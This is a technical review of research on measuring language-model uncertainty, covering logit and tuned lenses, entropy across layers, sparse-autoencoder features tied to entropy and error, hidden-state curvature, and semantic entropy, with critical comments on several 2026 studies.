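The size of the hidden state also limits which distributions a model can produce. Yang and colleagues described this limit, called the softmax bottleneck, in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017). Suppose a matrix $A$ lists the true log-probability of every token in every context. If the hidden state has fewer than $\mathrm{rank}(A) - 1$ dimensions, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. The bottleneck seems to have little effect on the most likely tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that two dimensions are enough to give the top token and its probability to any precision. Basri and Jacobs (2026),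 in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, prove that even a random unembedding can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, and their experiments on trained matrices support this. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice. Entropy also depends on unlikely tokens. In the example with 84 unlikely tokens, the way they share their 0.2 of the probability supplies 1.28 of the 2 bits, so accurate probabilities for the top few tokens do not guarantee an accurate entropy.

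### Reading a token distribution from a middle layer

The unembedding normally acts only on the output of the last layer, but nothing prevents researchers from applying it earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 and called it the logit lens. If $x_\ell$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$, the lens gives a distribution for that layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)\big)$$

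This is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Middle layers may arrange information differently from the last one, however, and the logit lens makes no allowance for that. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first applies a learned correction:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$. Researchers train them on a large body of text to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final distribution, while the model stays unchanged.

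Computing one token's logit at every layer gives a trajectory with one number per layer. Trajectories use earlier hidden states as well as the last, so they can contain information that is missing from the final logits.

### What the logits reveal about an image

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues at Apple (2026) directly compared hidden states, trajectories and final logits in three open models that take images as well as text: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B. They showed each model an image and asked it to reply in one word whether the image contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere. An ideal summary of the image for this task would contain only one bit, indicating whether the object is present.

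The images included 2,400 computer-generated scenes from the CLEVR dataset, each with three to ten simple objects, and everyday photographs from MSCOCO. The researchers also made copies with increasing amounts of noise or blur, which made the models more likely to answer "no". They then trained probes, nearly all linear, to predict properties of the image from what the model had computed for the first token of its reply, and tested them on images not used in training.

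For the final logits, they varied the number $k$ of tokens available to the probe. They chose the $k$ tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data, so the set was the same for every image. With $k = 2$, the set contained only "yes" and "no". The larger values of $k$ were multiples of the number of layers, $L$, which was between 33 and 41. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated scenes. The last two rows give errors, so lower is better. The other rows give accuracy averaged over classes.

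| Property | In the question? | Baseline | Hidden state (best layer) | Top 2 logits | Top 2L logits | Top 15L logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the object asked about | Always | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Its colour | Sometimes | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its size | Sometimes | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Its material | Sometimes | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
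| Its position on a 3 × 3 grid | Never | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Type of noise | Never | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Noise level (error) | Never | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Number of background objects (error) | Never | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.78 | 1.27 | 0.84 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain very little information about the scene, but 70 or 80 logits contain most of the hidden state's information about the object the question asks about. The probes predicted that object's colour, size and material better when the question mentioned them, but half as many logits as layers were enough to predict unmentioned ones with high accuracy. The probes did worse on background objects. For their colour, size, material and shape, probes scored between 0.50 and 0.64 with twice as many logits as layers, and between 0.65 and 0.87 with the hidden state, where chance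 was 0.50.

The result was similar for the photographs. When the question was about something else, probes using the top two logits could not detect whether a person was in the picture. With 2L logits, their accuracy was 0.73 for Qwen3-VL-8B, 0.84 for LLaVA-7B and 0.76 for Llama-3.2-11B, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 from the hidden state.

Reading the middle layers gave surprisingly little advantage over reading the final logits. The tuned-lens trajectories of "yes" and "no" across L layers contain 2L numbers in total, so they were compared with the top 2L final logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, linear probes predicted the object's colour with an accuracy of 0.62 from the trajectories and 0.85 from the final logits. They predicted the number of background objects with an error of 1.13 from the trajectories and 1.27 from the final logits.

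Fedzechkina and colleagues write that the top two logits predict noise with high accuracy, but their own results are much weaker. On the generated scenes, the error was 0.77 or 0.78 for all three models, against a baseline of 1.00. The mix of questions may be part of the reason, since half were about an absent object, for which "no" is the right answer with or without noise.

One of the study's checks shows how much information entropy can lose even relative to two logits, though the study did not probe entropy itself. The researchers gave LLaVA-7B about 1,000 pairs of a photograph and an object in it, and computed the probability of "yes" from the logits of "yes" and "no" alone. This probability averaged 0.837 on clean photographs, 0.472 with moderate noise and 0.031 with the strongest noise. Distributions with these average probabilities have entropies of 0.64, 1.00 and 0.20 bits. As the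 image degrades, the entropy rises and then falls below its starting value, while the probability of "yes" falls steadily. A probability of 0.163 would give the same entropy as 0.837 but the opposite answer.

Many commercial models expose the 20 largest logits or log-probabilities at each step. To imitate this, the researchers hid all but the top 20 values for each reply and gave every hidden token the smallest visible value. For Qwen3-VL-8B, colour accuracy with 2L tokens fell from 0.85 to 0.45, still well above the baseline of 0.12. Tests on two properties beat chance with as few as 100 queries, though performance kept improving until around 5,000. A user could therefore learn things about an image that the reply does not mention.

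Fedzechkina and colleagues also suggest that such leakage could bias uncertainty measures like semantic entropy, for instance by making them depend on irrelevant features of an image. Their results give limited support for this. They report that these irrelevant properties did not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no", and a property can be decodable from dozens of small logits while hardly affecting entropy. To show a bias, they would have to vary one property while holding the question's difficulty fixed, and measure whether entropy changed.

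### Entropy layer by layer

Final entropy is one number per token. A lens gives an entropy for every layer, which recovers some of the information the final number leaves out. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) call this list of numbers an entropy profile. They interpret a rise from one layer to the next as the model adding candidates for the next token, and a fall as the model removing some.

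To check this interpretation, they counted the candidates at each layer, meaning the tokens in the smallest set whose total probability is at least 0.6. Changes in entropy and changes in this count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Neighbouring layers also shared many candidates. Entropy therefore tracks the number of candidates in the lens distributions fairly well, much as one would expect from its formula.

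The profiles varied more by model family than by size. In GPT models, entropy started high and gradually fell. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end. So an entropy of 3 bits halfway through a network could be normal in one family and unusual in another.

The profiles also differed between tasks. Ali and colleagues gave models short children's stories and asked them to continue the story, count its words or identify its main idea or subject. A classifier then tried to identify the kind of task by comparing each profile with the most similar ones. In Gemma-2-2B, its AUROC was 0.77 with the last layer's entropy alone and 0.90 with all layers. The middle layers clearly add information, but much of it may concern the kind of text being written, since a word count and the next scene of a story look very different however uncertain the model is.

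Correctness is a more relevant test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the same method separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) measured how much of such a signal comes from the final layer. They tested six post-trained models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on MMLU and on trivia questions. At each layer and token position, they recorded the entropy of the lens distribution, the surprise and rank of the token the model eventually produced, and whether that token was among the most likely. A classifier trained on all these values had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU.

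In every model, entropy and surprise at the final layer were the most important single inputs on trivia, but a classifier that used all the other layers did better than one that used only the final layer. Both can be true because the other layers supply dozens of times as many inputs, including those from the second-to-last layer. The results show that final-layer entropy misses part of the available signal, but they don't establish that middle layers are better indicators of whether the answer is correct.

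Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the hidden state from a single layer at the first position. On trivia, these had AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.77, lower than the lens classifier's, even though the lens values are computed from hidden states. Part of the gap arises because the lens classifier uses every layer and position. Part may also arise because the lens has already done calculations that a classifier could not easily learn from a few thousand examples.

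Post-training seems to change where in the network entropy falls. Meng, Xie and Chen (2026), in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, logit-lens entropy had dropped below 2.5 nats (equivalent to about 12 equally likely tokens) by layer 10. In the post-trained version, it stayed above 5 nats (about 148 tokens) until between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed a similar but smaller difference. A wider comparison showed the same pattern in a 72-billion-parameter model, but it used only problems that the post-trained model solved and the base model did not, so it does not show whether the difference is as large on problems that both can solve.

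Meng and colleagues then asked whether a late fall in entropy also distinguishes correct solutions within a single base model. For each token $t$, they found the first layer at which entropy was at most 0.25 nats, checking every fourth layer, and averaged its relative depth over the $n$ tokens of the solution:

$$d_t = \min\{\ell : H_\ell(t) \le 0.25\}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{d_t}{L}$$

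If entropy never fell that low, they set $d_t$ to $L$. They sampled 16 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B for each of 500 mathematics problems. Of the solutions with the lowest $D$, 17% were correct, compared with 41% of those with the highest. But $D$ only weakly predicted whether an individual solution was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.6.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether $D$ could help choose the best of the 16 solutions. $D$ alone gave 63.2% accuracy, compared with 68.7% for final-layer entropy and 68.4% for the solution's overall probability. Combining $D$ with that probability raised accuracy to 71.6%. On difficult science questions, however, the combination scored 36.2%, slightly below the 36.9% from final-layer entropy alone. These figures support the claim that depth adds something to probability on some tasks but is a poor guide by itself. That claim is narrower than Meng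 and colleagues' conclusion that the useful signal lies in the depth profile rather than the final layer.

### What a lens can misreport

A model never computes the distributions that a lens shows for its middle layers. High entropy there may mean that many tokens are still candidates, or that the layer already encodes an answer in a form the unembedding cannot read until later layers convert it. The late fall in entropy after post-training fits either explanation. Meng and colleagues call the logit lens an imperfect probe. Fitting a separate tuned lens to each version of the model would help distinguish the two explanations, because any entropy difference between versions that is due only to the form of the hidden states should then shrink.

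Low entropy can also be misleading. Many models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and vectors into logits at the end. In such a model, applying the unembedding after the first layer may recover the token the model has just read. The distribution would then be sharply peaked but wouldn't predict the next token.

The tuned lens corrects for differences in form, but because it is trained to predict the final output, it can use any feature that correlates with that output, including one that the later layers don't use. It may also fit poorly outside its training data. Fedzechkina and colleagues trained their lenses on text and then applied them to questions about images.

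In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the choice of lens made little difference. On trivia with Llama-2-13B, for example, the AUROC was 0.847 with the logit lens and 0.846 with the tuned lens. This doesn't show that either lens reads the layers accurately, because a classifier can learn to use a distorted reading as long as the distortion is consistent.

Ali and colleagues tested whether changes in entropy between layers affect a model's answers on MMLU by skipping the layers where entropy rose most, the layers where it fell most, or layers chosen at random. In the Llama models, skipping just the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping the layers with the largest rises also did more damage than skipping those with the largest falls in three of four Gemma models, but the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B showed the reverse. However, skipping a layer removes everything it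 does, not just its effect on entropy. Llama's entropy starts low and then climbs, so its largest rise probably comes in an early layer, which every later layer depends on. Testing the rise itself would require changing how many candidates a layer leaves open while preserving the rest of its output.

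## Internal features linked to entropy and to error

A sparse autoencoder allows finer tests than skipping whole layers. It is a network trained to rewrite a hidden state $x$ as a sum of many learned directions, only a few of which are active at once:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed vector, each direction $d_j$ is called a feature, and $z_j$ measures how active that feature is at that token. Some features correspond to recognisable concepts. Researchers can compare a feature's activity across different kinds of questions, or remove the feature without changing the rest of the hidden state.

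In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method to ask whether the features that are more active when entropy is high are also more active when the answer is wrong. Entropy could predict errors because one internal signal underlies both, or because separate signals tend to appear on the same hard questions.

### Sorting features by entropy and by error

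Patel and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using half of them to find features and the other half to test the results. For each question, they computed the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four answer letters. They labeled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest entropy "uncertain", and left out the middle half.

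They then ran two comparisons for every feature in every layer. To find features linked to uncertainty, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones, so that only entropy differed. To find features linked to error, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. A feature counted as linked if it was more active in the uncertain or wrong group, with a p-value below 0.05.

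| Features linked to | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy only ("pure uncertainty") | 700 | 7,766 |
| Wrong answers only ("pure incorrectness") | 255 | 3,778 |
| Both ("confounded", here called mixed) | 102 | 934 |

Only 13% of the features linked to high entropy in Llama, and 11% in Gemma, were also linked to error. The uncertainty features also differed more between groups: in the last layers, the group averages for some of them were more than six standard deviations apart, while the gap for every incorrectness or mixed feature was below 0.8 standard deviations.

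### Removing the features

To suppress a set of features $S$, Patel and colleagues subtracted their contribution from the hidden state at the last token of the question:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j$$

They first suppressed features one at a time, taking up to five per layer from each category. Suppressing an incorrectness feature had almost no effect. Accuracy changed by an average of −0.03 percentage points across the 137 features tested in Llama and −0.01 across the 195 tested in Gemma.

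Suppressing a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10.2 points in Llama, where the feature was in the last layer, and 8.7 points in Gemma. Patel and colleagues call these features "functionally essential", but the description fits only some of them. In Llama, 63 of the 160 they tested could be suppressed individually without lowering accuracy, and suppressing all 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. The last-layer feature in Llama may also contribute directly to the choice of letter, in which case suppressing it would lower accuracy whether or not it represents uncertainty.

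The researchers tested the mixed features individually on the first half of the questions and selected only those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. They then suppressed the selected features together on the second half. As a control, they suppressed the same number of randomly chosen active features in each layer, after screening them in the same way.

| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Average entropy |
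|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 mixed | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 mixed | 67.85% | 0.278 |

Entropy fell by 75% in Llama and 47% in Gemma. The control makes it unlikely that removing just any 55 features would have lowered entropy as much, though it matched the number of features rather than the size of the change to the hidden state. Removing the features also lowered entropy on two other sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC-Challenge and RACE, and raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points.

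The gains in accuracy are small. Llama's gain of 1.1 points is about 77 more correct answers out of roughly 7,000. Gemma's gain of 0.2 points is about 14 more, which could easily be due to chance.

### Lower entropy without better answers

The model became much more confident while its accuracy stayed near 62%, so low entropy was not a sign that its answers were reliable. Average entropy fell by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205. If these values are in nats and the three less likely letters share their probability equally, the top letter's probability rose from about 76% to about 96%, though averages hide a lot of variation between questions.

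Patel and colleagues also screened Llama's mixed features only for lowering entropy, and 86 passed. Suppressing these features reduced entropy by 0.60, about as much as the 0.62 reduction from suppressing the original 55, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points. Someone who saw only the drop in entropy could not tell which of the two interventions had damaged the model.

Entropy can still be useful in an unmodified model. Before any features were suppressed, Llama's output entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.805. But that relationship depends on the mechanisms that normally produce the entropy, and an intervention can change the entropy without changing the model's knowledge.

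Suppressing the 55 features had much the same effect as lowering the temperature, partly because the screening kept only features whose removal had roughly that effect. Some of these features might work through the final normalisation, as entropy neurons do. This could be tested by repeating the suppression with the normalisation's denominator held fixed, as Stolfo and colleagues did for single neurons.

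Mixed features also predicted errors. A classifier using only three of them from layer 18 of Llama had an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 from output entropy. Patel and colleagues used the classifier to decide which questions the model should answer. When the model answered only questions it was estimated to have at least a 60% chance of getting right, it answered 53% of them, with an accuracy of 81%. Offering the model "I don't know" as a fifth option worked less well. The model still answered 91% of the questions, with an accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 66.0% when the classifier selected 90% of them.

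Output entropy has a higher AUROC than the three features, which suggests that declining the questions with the highest entropy would have worked about as well. The features do have the practical advantage of being available a little over halfway through the network, before the model has computed any output.

### How separate the categories are

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are "distinct internal phenomena", but their definition of uncertainty limits what this can mean. They count a question as uncertain when the model's probabilities for four letters are spread out, so the uncertainty features are by definition those that correlate with output entropy. The experiment can show which of these features also affect entropy, but not that the model has an internal uncertainty separate from its output, because it never measures uncertainty any other way.

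The boundaries between categories are also unstable. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy and left none out, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features and 16.4% of Gemma's kept their label, and most became mixed. But 90.2% of Llama's mixed features and 63.1% of Gemma's stayed mixed. One likely reason is that a feature counted as "pure" whenever one of the two comparisons failed to reach significance, which may happen because there are too few questions. The median split used twice as many questions, and Llama's mixed category grew to 4.6 times its original size.

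Patel and colleagues reply that the stricter cut-off isolates the clearest incorrectness features, so their lack of effect is real. But some of these features may be false positives. With a cut-off of 0.05, a feature with no link to error can have up to a 5% chance of passing, and the researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for this. Suppressing false positives would have no effect, and they would not help predict errors. Consistent with this, classifiers trained on incorrectness features performed near chance.

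Information about errors may also be spread too thinly for single features to reveal it. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 24,576 features from the sixth layer of GPT-2 Small and found that 307 correlated with correctness after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Each explained less than 6% of the variation, whereas linear probes, which can combine every dimension of the hidden state, explained more than 35%. Removing features one at a time might therefore miss a signal that many of them carry together.

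More generally, a feature's role should not be inferred from its activity. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that comparing features' activity across prompts generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. They cite Patel and colleagues as an example of finding features through such comparisons. Ordinary prompts vary the hidden state only in certain directions, so two networks could give identical outputs for all of those states and still respond differently when an intervention moves the state in another direction.

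Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention from the model's gradient instead:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^{\top}\,\nabla F(x)\big]$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the change made to the hidden state, and $\nabla F(x)$ shows how sensitive the output $F$ is to small changes in each direction. The tests used autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe fitted to the activations was right in only 17–35%.

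In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

Patel and colleagues intervened by suppressing features, so their results hold for those features but are hard to generalise to the rest of a category. They chose the features with the largest differences in activity, which aren't necessarily those with the largest effects, and in Gemma they tested only 195 of 3,778 incorrectness features. Choosing features by gradient could reveal some that have an effect.

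In a smaller study, *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Harshavardhan (2026) sampled 20 answers from Gemma-2-2B to each of a set of factual questions and measured the entropy of the answers' first words. He then looked for "rival" features, pairs in which one tends to be less active when the other is more active. Rivalry was significantly stronger on high-entropy questions at two of the 13 layers he examined.

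Pushing the hidden state at layer 10 from one rival feature towards the other changed 20% of outputs, compared with 14% for a random direction. However, layer 10 wasn't one of the two layers with a significant difference. A rivalry score for individual questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, below the 0.808 from the probability of the model's top token. The results fit the idea that competing candidates raise entropy, but the effects are modest and come from one small model.

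### Curvature of the hidden-state path

Sparse autoencoders describe one token position at a time. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini examined how the hidden state moves between positions in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*. At a given layer, the hidden states of successive tokens form a path through a space with thousands of dimensions. The curvature at token $k$ is the angle between one step and the next:

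$$v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k, \qquad c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

The angle is 0° if the path continues straight ahead and 90° if it turns at a right angle. The researchers averaged the three most recent angles. They expected straighter paths to go with lower entropy, because a straight path is easier to extrapolate to the next state.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, curvature correlated with next-token entropy. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where paths are straightest, but even there it was only about 0.15, so curvature explained about 2% of the variation in entropy. The relationship was weak early in Pythia's training and strengthened sharply about 0.7% of the way through, as the paths began to straighten.

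To test for a causal link between curvature and entropy, King and colleagues nudged one token's hidden state at a middle layer by a fifth of the distance to the next token's hidden state. They tried 300 nudges per token in each of several kinds of direction and compared the resulting changes in curvature and entropy. They found no reliable relationship for nudges in random directions or in the directions along which hidden states vary most overall. When the nudges followed the recent path of the text's hidden states, increases in curvature went with increases in entropy. The relationship was strongest for nudges within the plane of the last two steps between tokens.

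The researchers had weighted the results so that every kind of nudge changed curvature by a similar amount. Bends of the same size therefore affected entropy in some directions but not in others, so curvature alone does not determine entropy. King and colleagues argue that only bends along the path matter because the model extrapolates along it. A simpler explanation that also fits the results is that later layers may be especially sensitive to those directions, so moving the state along them changes both the prediction and the curvature.

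The direction of the effect also depends on the layer. In Pythia's late layers, nudges that increased curvature along the path lowered entropy instead of raising it. They also scrambled the ranking of possible next tokens, so King and colleagues attribute the reversal to general disruption.

They also trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, penalizing curvature in layers 7 and 8 in some and rewarding it in others. Straighter paths slightly lowered entropy on all three test datasets, and more curved paths raised it on two. The researchers measured this only on sentences where training had changed curvature in the intended direction.

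Average loss stayed about the same in all the models. For a perfectly calibrated model, average loss equals average entropy, because both measure expected surprise. If entropy falls while loss stays the same, the model has become more confident without predicting better. As in Patel and colleagues' experiment, changing the hidden states changed entropy but did little to improve the predictions. However, King and colleagues found only a small effect and did not test whether curvature helps predict wrong answers.

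### Directions for different kinds of doubt

Output entropy does not show why a model is uncertain, so *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate four kinds of uncertainty inside a model: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. It defined each kind by a set of words rather than by entropy or by whether answers were correct.

The method relies on a lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It measures how small changes to a middle layer's hidden state affect the final hidden state, averaged over ordinary text. The result is a matrix $\bar J$, which can be used in reverse to find the direction in the middle layer that makes the model more disposed to produce a word $a$:

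$$g_a = \bar J^{\top}(\gamma \odot w_a)$$

Here $w_a$ is the word's row in the unembedding, and $\gamma$ is the scaling vector of the final normalisation. For each kind of uncertainty, Braun and colleagues averaged the directions of words such as "unclear" or "contradictory" and subtracted the average for words that express certainty, such as "doubtless". They then made the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another.

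They tested three open reasoning models, including Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and Qwen3.5 with 27 billion, on 1,000 questions sampled from each of four benchmarks. At the end of the model's reasoning, they measured how closely the hidden state two-thirds of the way through the network aligned with the four directions. They compared this score with the average token entropy and also tested the product of the two. Because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, they also made the comparison using only answers of similar length. The table shows AUROCs for separating right from wrong answers.

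| Model | Comparison | Length alone | Entropy | Internal score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | All answers | 0.701 | 0.683 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| Gemma 4 | Similar length | 0.521 | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 | All answers | 0.677 | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3.5 | Similar length | 0.527 | 0.689 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral 1.1 | All answers | 0.678 | 0.608 | 0.685 | 0.657 |
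| Magistral 1.1 | Similar length | 0.523 | 0.626 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

For answers of similar length, combining the internal score with average entropy detected errors better than either measure alone in every model. The internal score therefore contains information about errors that average entropy doesn't capture. However, the gains over entropy were only about 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen, and an AUROC near 0.7 still leaves many errors undetected. The results also don't show that this information is entirely absent from the output distribution, because the two measures differ in position as well as source. The internal score comes from a single point after the reasoning, while the entropy is averaged over all of it.

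Averaging entropy has its own weakness, because the average can fall even when the model has learned nothing. Braun and colleagues showed this on 24 short factual questions by inserting counting sequences of up to 20,000 tokens into Gemma 4's reasoning while keeping its answer the same. Average entropy fell towards the low value typical of counting. The internal score changed only modestly and then levelled off.

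Two results suggest that the four directions do not simply reflect hedging words in the model's reasoning. First, the number of hedging words predicted errors less well than the internal score did. Second, in the 77% of Gemma's responses whose reasoning contained none of these words, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as the 0.684 for all responses.

Braun and colleagues also looked for the four kinds of uncertainty without starting from word lists. For each kind, they wrote twelve pairs of prompts that were identical except that one prompt in each pair contained the source of uncertainty. One pair is a question about two vans. In one version "it" was three-quarters full, and in the other the morning van was. They averaged the differences between Qwen3.5's hidden states for such pairs and used the lens to rank all 248,320 tokens by how closely they aligned with the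 result. "Ambiguous" ranked second and "ambiguity" fifth.

This is better evidence of an internal state linked to uncertainty than Patel and colleagues could provide, because the prompts define the uncertainty without any use of output entropy. But recognising a problem in a text is different from being unsure of an answer. One question in the pairs for general doubt says that a kitten weighs 9 kilograms, then asks how much it weighs. The hidden states aligned with "dubious" and "suspicious", even though the question states the answer. The kinds of uncertainty also overlap, since the directions for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 before any adjustment.

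Finally, Braun and colleagues added the directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states at layers 32 to 54 of 64. In their examples, the model became hesitant even about simple questions. They interpret this as causal evidence that the directions shape behaviour. But they built the directions from the words a model uses to express doubt, so adding them should almost automatically make such words more likely. The evidence also consists of individual examples from one model. Measuring output entropy and accuracy before and after steering, with random directions for comparison, would show whether the directions affect the model's confidence or mainly its wording. Other researchers have made such measurements for an internal surprise signal and found that steering it changes entropy.

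## Spread over tokens and uncertainty about the answer

Output entropy can be high when only the wording of a reply is uncertain, and its average over tokens can be low when the answer is uncertain. Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The city is Paris", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The entropy over these replies is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49 bits, but the answer entropy is zero because all three give the same answer. Now suppose a ten-token reply opens with "Yes" or "No", each with a probability of 0.5, and the other nine tokens are nearly certain once the first is chosen. Output entropy is 1 bit at the first token and close to zero at the rest, so the average is about 0.1 bits per token even though the two answers are equally likely.

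One equation covers both cases. If $S$ is the full text of the reply and $A$ is the answer it gives, then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[H_t] = H(S) = H(A) + H(S \mid A)$$

Here $H_t$ is the output entropy at token $t$, averaged over everything the model might have written before it. The sum of these averages over the reply equals the entropy of the distribution over whole replies. That total is the answer entropy, $H(A)$, plus the spread over different wordings of the same answer, $H(S \mid A)$. Token entropies can give only the total, not the size of each part. In the Paris example, $H(A)$ is 0 and $H(S \mid A)$ is 1.49 bits, while in the yes/no example, $H(A)$ is 1 bit and $H(S \mid A)$ is almost 0.

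### Estimating answer entropy by sampling

Semantic entropy estimates $H(A)$ from repeated answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector of fabricated answers in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question $N$ times at a temperature above zero, so that the replies can differ.
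2. Group the replies that have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues put two replies together if each implies the other, which a second model judges.
3. Take each group's share of the samples, or of their total probability, as the probability $q_c$ of that answer, and compute the entropy:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c q_c \log_2 q_c$$

Suppose ten replies to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" include six that name George Eliot, three that name Jane Austen and one that names Charlotte Brontë. The semantic entropy is 1.30 bits. If one of the six gives Eliot's real name, Mary Ann Evans, and the second model doesn't group it with the other five, that error creates a fourth group and raises the entropy to 1.69 bits.

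According to Toney-Wails and Wails, Kuhn and colleagues originally tested semantic entropy with OPT models on trivia and on questions about short passages, and found that it outperformed the baseline measures.

The main drawback is the extra computation. Five samples take about five times as much computation as one reply, and grouping them can require ten comparisons. Small samples also give coarse estimates. Five replies can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so semantic entropy can take only seven values, from 0 to 2.32 bits. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, all five samples agree in one of every 16 attempts on average, and the estimate is then 0 bits instead of 1. Agreement between samples doesn't guarantee a right answer, since a model can repeat the same error in every sample, and preference training can make samples more alike.

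### A conflict in a study of small models

Mudgal (2026) argues in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* that small models need semantic entropy because their token entropy is useless. The study gave yes/no and multiple-choice questions to models of 360 million to 1 billion parameters. Mudgal reports that average token entropy was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of models and tests, whether or not the answers were right. Mudgal then sampled five answers per question and passed the question to a larger model if semantic entropy exceeded a threshold. In the best cases, accuracy rose by 50 percentage points.

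The study's main example conflicts with the token probabilities it reports. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered a four-option question with "D" at a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. According to Mudgal, the small models gave every token in such replies a probability above 0.999. At a probability of 0.999, the chance of three or more of five samples differing from "D" is about one in 100 million.

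The sampling settings make an answer other than "D" even less likely. Mudgal used a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution further, and top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens needed to reach a total probability of 95%. When one token has a probability above 0.999, it is the only one kept, so all five samples should have been "D". Averaging over a longer reply can't explain the conflict, because a single token with 1 bit of entropy would still give an average of 0.008 bits over 128 tokens, the longest reply allowed.

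The samples therefore probably didn't come from the distribution whose entropy Mudgal measured. Semantic routing typically used around 640 tokens per question, exactly five times the 128-token limit, whereas Mudgal describes ordinary multiple-choice replies as often 2 to 5 tokens long. If the samples ran to the limit, the letter the software extracted from each may not have been the model's first choice.

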